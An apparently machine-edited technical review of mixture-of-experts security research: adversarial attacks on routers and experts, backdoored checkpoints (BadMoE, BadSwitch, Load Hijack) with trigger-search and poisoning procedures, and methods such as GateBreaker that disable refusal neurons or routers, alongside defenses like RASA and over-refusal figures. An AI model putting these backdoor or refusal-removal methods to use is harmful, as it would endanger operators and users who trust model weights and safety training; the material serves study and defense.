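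Since V-MoE kept its lead anyway, Puigcerver and colleagues suspect that its experts give similar outputs for inputs near a routing boundary. Switching experts would then be mostly harmless, but the experts would be somewhat redundant. On JFT-300M, robustness improved with more experts up to 16 and little beyond that, while on ImageNet all the models with more than two experts did about equally well.

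They also tried to make the attack overload experts, since V-MoE can ignore tokens that exceed an expert's capacity. Adding the load-balancing losses to the attack's objective gave no significant advantage, but they weighted these losses as in training, so an attack that puts more weight on overloading might do better.

### Training routers and experts in turn

Ordinary adversarial training helped V-MoE but worked badly for MoE versions of convolutional networks, an older design for images. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built each expert from a subset of a layer's channels, the filters that process the image. In most tests, each layer had two experts with half the channels each, and a router picked one of them for each image.

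Researchers traced the vulnerability of mixture-of-experts (MoE) networks to adversarial images by training the parts separately. When they trained only the routers against attacks, the ResNet-18 MoE's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 0% to 37.6%. A small dense network, about the size of the part of the MoE that runs for each image, reached 47.7% with ordinary adversarial training.

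Robust routers were not enough to protect the network, because the attack often succeeded without changing their choices. Every routing choice stayed the same for 76.3% of images, and the published figures imply that the network misclassified about 58% of these. The implied error rate was about 75% when the routing changed, so routing changes probably caused some of the errors here.

Training the experts next made the whole network more robust but the routers less robust, since the routers had adapted to the old experts. Chen and colleagues' method, AdvMoE, therefore alternates between training the routers and training the experts. In each step, it generates altered images and updates the routers with the experts fixed, then generates new altered images from a different batch and updates the experts with the routers fixed. This takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial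 training.

The table shows accuracy on attacked images after adversarial training. AutoAttack is a collection of attacks that researchers use to check whether PGD overstates a model's robustness.

| Network and images | Attack | Full dense | Small dense | MoE, ordinary method | MoE, AdvMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 50.1% | 48.1% | 45.6% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 44.7% | 42.2% | 40.4% | 45.1% |
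| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 55.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 45.1% | 44.1% | 41.1% | 45.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 44.5% | 38.1% | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | PGD | 44.6% | 41.2% | 35.6% | 43.3% |

With the ordinary method, the MoE network did worse than the small dense one in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. AdvMoE beat the small dense network in all 12 and the full dense network in nine, while using 57 to 72% less arithmetic than the full network.

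AdvMoE's robustness gain over the full dense network nearly disappears under AutoAttack. In the four combinations where Chen and colleagues used both attacks, the gain was 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points under the other attack but only 0.1 to 0.8 under AutoAttack. AdvMoE's main benefit is therefore about the same robustness with much less computation. In a short test on a vision transformer MoE, accuracy under attack was 45.9% with AdvMoE and 44.6% with ordinary adversarial training.

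### Stronger attacks on experts and routers

A PGD attack on a whole MoE model can make it look much more robust than it is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tested a model with four ResNet-18 networks as experts and a router that picks one per image. Without any defence, it classified 52.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD. When they aimed PGD at the experts alone, with the same limit on pixel changes, accuracy fell to 3.1%, so the first attack had missed changes that the second one found. One reason may be that picking a single expert is an abrupt choice, which gives the attack no gradient to follow. But replacing that choice with a weighted average while computing the attack lowered accuracy under the first attack only to 46.0%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

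Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training was unstable. In one run, accuracy on clean images suddenly fell by more than 20 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the router sending altered images to an expert that was not yet robust. Their method, RT-ER, therefore also trains the router's second-ranked expert to give similar outputs for clean and altered images.

Because RT-ER reduces accuracy on clean images, they combined a standard MoE, F_S, with a robust one, F_R:

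F(x) = (1 − α) F_S(x) + α F_R(x)

In the table, α is 0.7. The last column gives the lowest accuracy when AutoAttack targeted the whole system or one of its parts.

| Model | Clean images | PGD on the whole | AutoAttack on the whole | Lowest under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | 92.1% | 52.5% | 14.3% | 3.0% |
| AdvMoE | 76.8% | 58.7% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| RT-ER | 77.8% | 69.1% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
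| Dual model, parts trained separately | 89.8% | 67.8% | 33.6% | 14.3% |
| Dual model, parts trained together | 92.3% | 74.6% | 54.6% | 45.6% |

RT-ER's accuracy on clean images is 75.9% in the AutoAttack comparison. The jointly trained dual model has the best balance between clean accuracy and robustness, but attacking its standard half reduces accuracy well below what RT-ER achieves alone. It also runs two MoE models for every image, which cancels part of the saving from sparse routing.

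Zhang and colleagues derive a guaranteed safe distance for a single MoE, equal to the correct class's lead divided by

Σ (r_i M_i + g_i L_i), over all experts

Here r_i is the Lipschitz constant of expert i's routing weight, and M_i is the largest score the expert can give the correct class. The two parts match those in Puigcerver and colleagues' bound. However, the derivation counts only the fall in the correct class's score, and a rival class's score can rise at the same time. The safe distance should be about half as large, as the paper's own formula for the dual model implies when α is 1. The guarantee also assumes that the routing weights change smoothly, but those of the tested router do not.

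They conclude that experts are much more vulnerable than routers, since attacks on the router left accuracy above 50%, but a stronger attack casts doubt on this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, attacked the router of an adversarially trained video classifier. Ordinary PGD on the router left accuracy above 42%. Their attack gives each video frame its own step size and pushes the router towards the expert it ranked lowest for the original clip, on the theory that this expert will handle the clip worst. They report that it outperformed PGD by nearly 24%, which, if they mean percentage points, would leave accuracy at about 20%. They propose training against attacks on the router and the experts together, much as AdvMoE and RT-ER do for images.

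### When routing helps and when it harms

Routing seems to help when it gives a model more capacity for its computing budget and every expert an attacker can reach is reasonably robust. It hurts when the router can send an altered image to an expert that has learned little about such images. Ordinary adversarial training does not reliably prevent this, because it mostly improves the experts that the router already picks.

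Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, found a similar pattern in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, where replacing one late block with an MoE layer made the network more robust under adversarial training but helped little under normal training. With one common balancing loss, the router collapsed onto a few experts. In some of these models, the router made the classifier easier to fool. Using a single fixed expert for every image gave about 25% accuracy under attack, which was better than the complete MoE and up to 7.5 points above the dense network.

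*Backdoor or Manipulation* (2025), which studies graph data, proposes training the router to treat strong disagreement between experts as a sign of tampering and to give more weight to the dissenting experts. This works only if some experts remain reliable under attack.

Adding experts does not always improve robustness. AdvMoE became less robust with ten experts, especially when each had few channels, and Pavlitska and colleagues saw robustness decline beyond about eight. V-MoE showed no such decline with up to 32. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that with many experts, each one receives too little training data. That would explain the difference, since V-MoE had far more training images.

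Evidence about language models is limited. Pavlitska and colleagues cite MoE-RBench, a 2024 study which concluded that MoE language models can be more robust than dense ones, depending on how developers train and run them. Tests of AdvMoE and RT-ER used only images. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only very small changes to the input, so it offers little assurance against attacks that replace whole words.

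## Poisoned checkpoints with a hidden routing trigger

An attacker who supplies the model can build in a backdoor trigger instead of searching for inputs that fool it. The attacker can then upload the altered checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as an improved version of a clean model. In MoE models, researchers have used such backdoors to change answers and to overload one of the operator's GPUs.

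Some model files can run malicious code as soon as a user loads them, so developers have introduced file scanners and a safer format called safetensors. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these measures do not examine what a model does while it is running, and that a learned response to a trigger looks like any other ability until the trigger appears. *BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found a probable backdoor in a language model on Hugging Face.

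### Why experts and routers are convenient hiding places

A change to one expert directly affects only the tokens that the router sends there. Wang and colleagues express this as a limit on how far altered experts can move a layer's output:

change in output ≤ Γ × m

Here m is the total weight that the router gives the altered experts for a token, and Γ is an upper limit on how much any one expert's output changes. If none of the altered experts runs, m is 0 and they have no direct effect. If their combined weight is 0.6, the output can change by up to 0.6Γ. An attacker therefore wants to alter experts that get little weight on ordinary text, and to use a trigger that raises that weight. Rarely used experts also tend to change less during later fine-tuning on clean data, because an expert learns from the tokens it processes.

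Routers are a convenient target for an attacker because they are small. Mixtral's 32 routers have about a million weights in total (8 experts × 4,096 numbers per token vector × 32 layers), or 0.002% of the model. By changing these weights, an attacker can redirect work from one GPU to another without altering any expert.

### Two rarely used experts

BadMoE, an attack by Wang and colleagues, has three steps. They first run 200 ordinary examples of a task through the model, count how often the router in one layer selects each expert, and choose the two it selects least often. An early version of the paper called these experts "dormant", but the newest calls them "task-underutilized", since an expert rarely used on one task may be heavily used on another. For example, one expert in OLMoE processed 4.5% of the tokens in a collection of general instructions but 72% of those in a collection of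 dialogues.

Next, they look for a two-token trigger that the existing router sends to these experts. The search minimises −(log p₁ + log p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the router's probabilities for the two experts. If p₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and p₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, this loss falls from 4.6 to 2.1. The search starts with two copies of "x" and runs for up to 250 rounds, trying 512 replacements in each. The final choice also favours triggers that score as reasonably natural under a small language model.

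Finally, they fine-tune the model on data in which 1% of the examples contain the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. This changes the two experts and the attention layers but not the router. (Zhang and colleagues describe BadMoE as poisoning the router too, which does not match its newest version.)

The table gives accuracy without the trigger, then the attack's success rate with it, averaged over three runs. For the last task, in which the attacker wants the model to insult the user, the table gives only the success rate.

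| Model | Film reviews | News topics | Emotions in tweets | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 97.8% / 99.8% | 92.5% / 99.6% | 85.6% / 61.6% | 97.8% |
| OLMoE | 97.4% / 99.8% | 92.8% / 100% | 85.5% / 76.3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 97.9% / 100% | 92.9% / 99.2% | 85.9% / 92.6% | 98.8% |

The poisoned models' accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of the same models fine-tuned on clean data. Across 2,464 prompts without the trigger, the insult appeared in only one response, from DeepSeek-MoE.

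An ordinary backdoor can work almost as well as BadMoE when there is no defence. With the phrase "Current year" as the trigger, Mixtral gave the attacker's answer to 99.9% of news items. BadMoE's specially chosen trigger helps mainly against defences. ONION, a filter that removes words that make a sentence look unnatural, cut the success rate of the trigger "Bad Magic" on Mixtral's insult task from 97.5% to 36.5%, but cut BadMoE's only from 100% to 96%.

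This resistance comes from the trigger, not from the choice of experts. When Wang and colleagues let the training change all the experts, ONION lowered the optimised trigger's success by 3 percentage points on Mixtral and 17 on OLMoE. When only the two chosen experts changed, the drops were 1 and 19 points. Choosing rarely used experts made the attack more successful on some tasks. On Mixtral's insult task, success was 98% with the least-used experts and 81% with random ones, but on news topics random experts also reached 98%.

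Once in place, the attack does depend on the two experts. Restoring their clean weights while the model processed triggered prompts reduced the attack's success to 0 out of 200 on all three models, whereas restoring two other experts had no effect. Forcing clean prompts through the altered experts never produced the insult, so the backdoor also depends on something that the trigger adds to the token vectors.

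### Defending against BadMoE

General-purpose defences mostly failed to stop BadMoE. On Mixtral's insult task, the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data, 85.5% after pruning (removing less important weights), and 81.5% after CROW, the most effective general defence tested. After longer fine-tuning, with three passes through 4,000 clean examples, it succeeded 92.5% of the time.

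Removing rarely used experts eliminated the attack but cut Mixtral's accuracy at classifying Amazon products from 75% to 46%. Sending tokens to other experts instead lowered the attack's success rate to 18% on Mixtral and 0.5% on OLMoE. Accuracy on the Amazon task fell less with this method, from 75% to 56% for Mixtral and from 52% to 47% for OLMoE. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, so each change affects a smaller part of the model.

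Counting how often each expert runs does not reveal the attack, because the trigger is only two tokens in a longer prompt. Even when every prompt contained the trigger, the altered experts ran less often than the median expert.

A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can do better. Wang and colleagues compared a BadMoE version of Mixtral and a harmlessly fine-tuned one with the original. Using the size of the experts' outputs, they flagged the BadMoE version on 55% of test prompts and the harmless one on 1%. They tested many prompts, but only one model and task. The comparison also identified both altered experts. However, the weights had changed by about as much as in harmless fine-tuning, so a defender cannot infer malicious intent from the amount of change. A cautious operator could restore the original experts without knowing whether the changes were malicious, but would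 lose any useful training those experts had received.

### Experts that react to the trigger

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, chose experts by how strongly they react to a trigger. Their attack, BadSwitch, first trains a model on data in which half the examples contain a temporary trigger, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin letter. It then compares each expert's average gradient on triggered examples, g_t, with its average gradient on clean ones, g_c:

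sensitivity = ‖g_t − g_c‖ + 0.5 ‖g_t‖ / ‖g_c‖

A tiny constant in the last denominator prevents division by zero. If the two gradients point the same way and have sizes of 5 and 1, the score is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. With sizes of 2 and 1.5, it is about 1.2.

During the same training, the attacker learns a vector for the final trigger and converts it to the three nearest tokens in the vocabulary. One triggered film review contained the stray words "adjective", "hospitality" and "BAC". The attacker then retrains the model, allowing triggered inputs to use only the most sensitive experts. These are 3 of the 8 experts in Google's Switch Transformer, 12 of 60 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 18 of 64 in DeepSeek-MoE.

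The table compares accuracy on clean inputs for an unpoisoned model and a BadSwitch model, and gives the attack's success rate.

| Model | Film-review accuracy | Success | News-topic accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 86.3% → 86.8% | 90.4% | 88.3% → 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 95.0% → 93.6% | 98.9% | 88.9% → 75.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 71.7% → 94.6% | 100% | 63.6% → 54.2% | 100% |

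On news topics, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 9 for DeepSeek-MoE, which an operator might well notice. The jump in DeepSeek-MoE's film-review accuracy suggests that the unpoisoned model was a poor baseline. The Switch Transformer's 90.4% success on film reviews is also a favourable figure, since it comes from the first of ten passes through the training data and success in later passes ranged from 70% to 86%.

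Zhao and colleagues found that BadSwitch preserved more accuracy on these tasks than the older attacks they tested, but they poisoned half the training data for all of the attacks. In their test, BadNets, which uses a fixed word or phrase as its trigger, left DeepSeek-MoE with 27% accuracy on news topics. Wang and colleagues measured 92.5% accuracy with 1% of the data poisoned.

Zhao and colleagues tested defences only on the Switch Transformer. For news topics, the ONION filter lowered BadSwitch's success rate from 99.50% to 94.07%, with accuracy at 87.18%, and partial retraining on clean data lowered the success rate to 92.57%. BadSwitch was less robust on other tasks. Its success rate fell to 79% with the filter and 75% with retraining on film reviews, and to 65% and 68% respectively on a task requiring long answers to questions.

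BadSwitch may not work on someone else's server. It uses a rule that restricts the choice of experts when an input contains the trigger, but ordinary serving software does not check for triggers. Wang and colleagues therefore trained BadSwitch on their three models and ran it without the rule. The attack succeeded 0.9% to 1.8% of the time on news topics and at most 16% of the time on any task. They were testing a rival to their own attack and had to adapt it to other models, so the result needs independent confirmation.

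Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that the rule adds little. When they let triggered inputs use all eight of the Switch Transformer's experts, which amounts to ordinary routing, the attack's success rate on film reviews was 87.0% and accuracy was 88.9%. A publisher could train a backdoor this way without special software, but it would be much like a backdoor in a dense model.

### A trigger that moves work to one GPU

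In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang and colleagues present Load Hijack, an attack that alters only the routers so that text after the trigger goes to a target set of experts on one GPU. In the test on Mixtral with four GPUs, the targets were experts 6 and 7, which share the last GPU and receive 24.5% of assignments in the clean model, close to an even share. Unlike RepetitionCurse, the attack works with varied, ordinary text after the trigger, so a filter for repeated tokens would not catch it.

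Zhang and colleagues tried the obvious attack, rewarding the router for choosing the target experts whenever the trigger is present, but the router sent every token to those experts, with or without the trigger. The reward did not penalize changes to the routing of ordinary text, so the router could increase it by giving the target experts higher scores for every token. Adding the load-balancing loss did not prevent this.

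The table shows the share of Mixtral's assignments that went to the two target experts after each kind of training.

| Training | Text with the trigger | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Trigger reward only | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger reward and load-balancing loss | 100% | 100% |
| After stage 1 | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| After stage 2 | 91.8% | 33.5% |
| After stage 3 | 94.5% | 23.4% |

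Stage 1 uses no trigger. It trains the model to send the target experts much less ordinary text than they normally receive, so the next stage starts from the opposite of the failure above. Like the later stages, it also trains the model to keep predicting text well.

Stage 2 introduces the trigger and trains on each text both with and without it. It rewards the use of the target experts on the triggered version and adds a second loss:

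L_gap = max(0, γ − (m_triggered − m_ordinary))

Each m is the average probability that the router gives the target experts, and γ is the smallest difference that the attacker will accept. Suppose γ is 0.6, m_triggered is 0.9 and m_ordinary is 0.5. The difference is 0.4, so the loss is 0.2. Lowering m_ordinary to 0.3 would bring the loss to zero. Raising both probabilities equally would not reduce it, so the router has to treat the two versions differently. After this stage, though, the router still sent ordinary text to the target experts more than normal.

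Stage 3 corrects that by training the altered router to match the clean router's probabilities for each token of ordinary text, while keeping the gap loss. It also penalises uneven routing in selected layers, because an average over the whole model can look normal even when a few layers are heavily skewed. For example, if 4 of Mixtral's 32 layers sent 90% of ordinary assignments to the target experts and the other 28 sent 15%, the average would be 24.4%, almost the same as in the clean model.

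The experiment added the stages in order and did not test stages 2 and 3 without stage 1, so it does not show whether the warm-up is necessary.

Zhang and colleagues also built the attack into Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE and tested each model on four text datasets. Between 92.3% and 95.6% of triggered assignments reached the target experts. On ordinary text, the share of assignments reaching those experts stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the clean model's.

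They measured delays only on Mixtral, running in vLLM on four RTX A6000 GPUs. When every prompt contained the trigger, the 99th-percentile time to first token was 1.43 times normal and throughput was 0.86 times normal. The target GPU did an estimated 49 times as much expert work as the comparison GPU, but its processing cores were only 1.6 times as busy, presumably because attention and other work also occupied every GPU.

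### How well hidden the altered router is

The altered router makes the model worse even without the trigger. Mixtral's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, rose by about a third, from 9.10 to 12.20. Its accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests, fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues cite this and the small losses for OLMoE as evidence that accuracy can survive the attack. Their summary omits Qwen1.5-MoE, whose accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.4% on HellaSwag and from 51.8% to 48.0% on ARC-Challenge.

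The damage to perplexity is compatible with the nearly normal expert shares on ordinary text, because the shares measure only how many assignments go to the target experts. A router can keep that total normal while sending many tokens to less suitable experts.

An operator would need the original model's scores to recognise a perplexity of 12.20 as suspicious. The publisher could also attribute the change to fine-tuning for a particular purpose, which can make a model worse at predicting general web text. Comparing the files with the original release would reveal more, since it is unusual for only the routers to differ, but the publisher could hide this by changing other weights as well.

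### Knowing where the experts are

Load Hijack relies on the publisher knowing which GPU holds each expert, and on that placement staying fixed. If the operator put experts 6 and 7 on different GPUs, each of those GPUs would get about 48% of the assignments, or 1.9 times its even share, instead of one GPU getting 3.8 times its share. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which has four target experts, putting one on each of four GPUs would leave the load almost even.

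However, the publisher may not need inside information. If experts are placed on GPUs in the default numerical order, routing tokens to experts 6 and 7 would overload Mixtral nearly as much as possible on two, four or eight GPUs. With eight, the two experts are on separate GPUs, and each of those GPUs would get about 47% of the assignments, again 3.8 times its even share of 12.5%.

A load balancer that copies busy experts could weaken a long Load Hijack attack once triggered traffic makes up enough of the load the balancer measures. DeepSeek's balancer gives each expert a number of copies proportional to its recent load, according to *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (2025), and most implementations then divide the expert's tokens evenly among the copies. *CRAFT* (2026) describes this balancer as widely adopted and reports that copying can make the load on the GPUs nearly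 even.

A short burst could end before then. *ReaLB* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, reports that recent load is a poor guide when traffic changes quickly and that outdated predictions can make the imbalance worse. Extra copies also use memory. In DeepSeek-V3, adding one expert per GPU in each layer takes about 2.4 gigabytes on every GPU.

### Auditing the load

Zhang and colleagues propose an audit that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target GPU. For every 24 prompts, the operator counts the assignments that each GPU receives and calculates

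skew = number of GPUs × share of assignments on the busiest GPU

The audit multiplies the busiest GPU's share of assignments by the number of GPUs, so an even load gives 1. With four GPUs, a fully triggered group gives 4 × 0.945 = 3.78, while ordinary groups averaged 1.04. The audit raises an alarm above 1.3, which means one GPU has more than 32.5% of the assignments.

Mixing triggered prompts with ordinary ones lowers the score. If 10% of the traffic is triggered, the target GPU gets 0.1 × 94.5% + 0.9 × 23.4% = 30.5% of the assignments, for a skew of 1.22. The measured skew was 1.21, which was too low for the audit to detect the attack. The audit did detect it when 20% of the traffic was triggered, and by the same calculation it would start detecting it at about 13%.

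An attacker who stays below the threshold gains little. At a skew of 1.21, the busiest GPU does about 16% more expert work than normal, compared with about 260% more in the full attack. If delay grows in proportion to the extra work, the increase in TTFT falls from 43% to about 3%. An attacker could do more harm by sending the triggered prompts close together, so that they fill one batch while the average over 24 prompts stays low.

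Spreading the attack over several GPUs might evade the audit, because the formula totals each GPU's assignments across all layers. If the altered routers overloaded GPU 0 in the first eight layers, GPU 1 in the next eight and so on, the totals would look even, but every layer would still have a straggler. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Scoring each layer separately would reveal the attack, but the threshold would have to be higher, since harmless text such as Nguyen and colleagues' maths questions can load a single layer very unevenly.

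An alarm also does not prove that anyone has tampered with the model. RepetitionCurse can produce the same skew in a clean checkpoint, so an operator who takes the model offline at every alarm would let an attacker shut it down by sending repeated tokens.

### Retraining the router

After an alarm, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune only the routers on ordinary C4 text, using the load-balancing loss and the usual text-prediction loss. On Mixtral, this took 2.8 hours, compared with 8.5 hours to create the backdoor on the same hardware. The share of triggered assignments that reached the target experts fell from 94.5% to 24.3%, almost exactly its level in the clean model.

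The repair removed the trigger's effect but only about a third of the other damage. Perplexity on ordinary C4 text fell from 12.20 to 11.15, still well above the original 9.10. An operator with a trusted copy of Mixtral could instead restore the original routers, which would undo the attack completely because nothing else had changed. Retraining is more useful when the publisher has also trained the other weights and no clean version of the routers fits them.

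It is unclear why the repair works, since the training text never contains the trigger and the altered router already balances ordinary text well. Perhaps even small changes to the routers' weights can erase the response to the trigger, because nothing in the new training rewards it. BadMoE's backdoor survived clean fine-tuning much better, but it depends on experts that clean text seldom reaches.

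Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the repair. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes P-Trojan, a method such an attacker might use. P-Trojan chooses the trigger's tokens before release so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task push the weights in similar directions. Later fine-tuning on clean data then tends to reinforce the backdoor. After fine-tuning, P-Trojan's success rate was two to four times that of earlier attacks.

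P-Trojan changes a model's answers, and no published work has tested the idea on MoE routers. It may be harder to apply there, because training that evens out routing on ordinary text would also have to strengthen very uneven routing on triggered text. These goals do not directly conflict, since the load-balancing loss is computed only on the text in the training batch, but they do not obviously support each other.

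The attacker could also move part of the backdoor out of the routers. When the trigger appears, altered attention layers could change the vectors of all the tokens after it, so that even an unaltered router sends them to the target experts. Retraining only the routers would leave those layers untouched. BadMoE shows that a trigger can steer its own two tokens through an unaltered router, but Load Hijack has to redirect the whole prompt, which is a much bigger change to hide.

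An operator would also struggle to tell whether a repair had worked. Zhang and colleagues confirmed theirs by sending the trigger, which a real operator would not know. The operator would therefore have to keep auditing the load after putting the model back into service.

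## Safety training that depends on a few experts

An ordinary MoE model may have a weakness that nobody planted, unlike the backdoors above. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and several papers since 2025 claim that in some MoE models this refusal depends on a small set of experts. If so, anyone who could disable those experts, or keep tokens from reaching them, could make the model answer harmful requests while otherwise working almost as before. There is good evidence that refusal depends on a small share of a model's neurons, but the evidence that it depends on only a few experts is weaker. It is also unclear whether dense models are less fragile.

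### Finding the experts behind a refusal

Researchers usually first compare how often each expert runs on harmful and harmless requests. Suppose an expert processes 30% of the tokens in harmful requests but only 5% in harmless ones. It might help the model refuse, or it might just process words about weapons. To find out, researchers disable the expert and count how many harmful requests the model then answers. They also need to disable other parts at random for comparison, since any damage might make the model stop refusing.

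Expert use varies with the input, so *SAFEx* (2025) repeats the comparison on many samples of prompts and keeps only the experts that stand out consistently. SteerMoE (2025) activates or deactivates chosen experts while the model runs. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that this can change how safely a model behaves.

In *GateBreaker*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) looked inside the experts for individual neurons that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They switched these neurons off in eight models and tested each model on more than 300 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully, as judged by another language model. For comparison, Wu and colleagues also switched off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

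| Model | Unaltered | Random neurons, all experts | Random neurons, same experts | Chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 56.9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 56.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 12.5% | 12.8% | 16.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 22.0% | 23.3% | 18.5% | 53.6% |
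| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9% | 12.5% | 28.4% | 76.9% |
| OpenPangu-Pro-MoE | 6.1% | 6.6% | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| Average | 7.4% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 64.9% |

The August 2026 version of *GateBreaker* reports that the chosen neurons made up at most 2.9% of those in the targeted layers. Damaging random neurons had almost no effect on most models, so the choice of neurons matters. Weakening the chosen neurons had a smaller effect than switching them off. On average, the models answered 22.4% of the requests at 35% suppression and 45.0% at 65%.

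However, these neurons were not confined to a few experts. Wu and colleagues searched the experts that ran most often on harmful requests, 24 of 128 in each layer of Qwen3 and 6 of 8 in each layer of Mixtral. When they searched only a third as many, the average fell from 64.9% to 37.0%. In the two models they examined more closely, the experts that ran often on harmful requests also ran often on harmless ones. They conclude that a dedicated "safety expert" may not exist.

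Disabling whole experts gave less consistent results. In GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-MoE, disabling the busiest experts first quickly weakened refusal, while starting with the least busy had little effect. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with random neurons, because busy experts contribute more to everything the model does. Mixtral answered 56.9% of harmful requests with one expert per layer disabled, but only 21.7% with two disabled and 33.5% with four. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of experts that produces refusals. Wu and colleagues also ran the SAFEx method on all eight models. It raised the average share of harmful requests answered to 29.9%, less than half of GateBreaker's effect.

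They describe the loss of general ability as negligible, but average accuracy on five language and reasoning tests fell by 2.4 to 6.6 percentage points. Some individual losses were much larger. Phi-3.5-MoE's score fell from 63.9% to 43.1% on ARC-Challenge, and DeepSeek-MoE's fell from 75.1% to 51.3% on a grammar test.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, interfered with the routers instead of the experts. Disabling the routers in five of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 MoE layers more than quadrupled the attack's success rate, to 79%. They also searched for combinations of experts that would make a model answer a harmful request. Across four model families, they found such combinations for an average of 90% of the requests in one collection and 98% in another. This shows that these combinations exist for nearly every request, but not that refusal normally depends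 on a few experts.

### Who could use this

All these interventions require control of the model's weights or of the model while it is running, which a customer of a hosted service does not have. They therefore threaten open-weight models and servers that an attacker has taken over.

Someone who controls the weights also has older ways to remove refusals. Meng and colleagues trained four MoE models on 300 harmful requests paired with answers. The models then answered 53 to 94% of harmful requests, compared with 6 to 61% before. GateBreaker takes less compute because it requires no training, but it does not give the attacker a fundamentally new ability.

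The neurons found in one model can also be used to attack models derived from it. Altering them in eight such models raised the average share of harmful requests answered from about 17% to 68%. One of the eight, a version of Qwen1.5-MoE that its developers had trained further on code, already answered 88.9% before Wu and colleagues altered it, apparently because ordinary fine-tuning had accidentally removed most of its refusals.

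Two papers from May 2026, RouteHijack and Misrouter, claim an effect through the input alone. If such an effect carried over to hosted services, it would matter far more than any attack on the weights. But a high success rate alone would not show that routing was the cause. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepInception, a 2023 jailbreak that does not target routing, succeeded more than 80% of the time on both OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

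### Retraining the experts that jailbreaks reach

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called RASA. They pair each harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that succeeds. For each expert, they then calculate

Δ = share of successful jailbreaks that activate it − share of refused requests that activate it

If an expert runs for 40% of the jailbreaks and 15% of the plain requests, its Δ is 0.25. Liang and colleagues call the experts with the highest Δ "safety-critical". Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals, whereas a high Δ marks an expert that is more active when refusal fails.

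RASA trains these experts, about 10 to 15% of each layer, to refuse the jailbreaks while the routers stay fixed. It then freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat a jailbreak more like the plain request. For each layer, the router's loss is

Σ p_e ln(p_e / q_e), over all experts

Here p_e is the average probability that the router gives expert e on plain requests, and q_e is the same average on jailbreaks. The loss is zero when the two averages match for every expert. With two experts, the loss is 0.22 if the averages are 0.5 and 0.5 on plain requests and 0.8 and 0.2 on jailbreaks. RASA repeats both steps for three rounds.

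The next table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that each model handled harmlessly. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and over-refusal is the share of harmless questions that the model refuses because they sound dangerous. SafeMoE (Kim et al., 2026) keeps a model's routing close to that of a safe reference model during fine-tuning.

| Model and defence | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | MMLU | Over-refusal |
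|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, none | 47% | 10% | 24% | 38% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SteerMoE | 50% | 13% | 27% | 38% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SafeMoE | 53% | 18% | 30% | 34% | 22% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 42% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, none | 4% | 4% | 9% | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SteerMoE | 7% | 8% | 11% | 74% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SafeMoE | 12% | 8% | 13% | 75% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 24% |

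RASA blocks nearly all of these attacks without lowering MMLU scores, but it raises the share of these harmless questions that Qwen3 refuses from 5% to 24%. With RASA, Mixtral responds harmlessly to at least 97% of the jailbreaks and refuses about 19% of the harmless questions.

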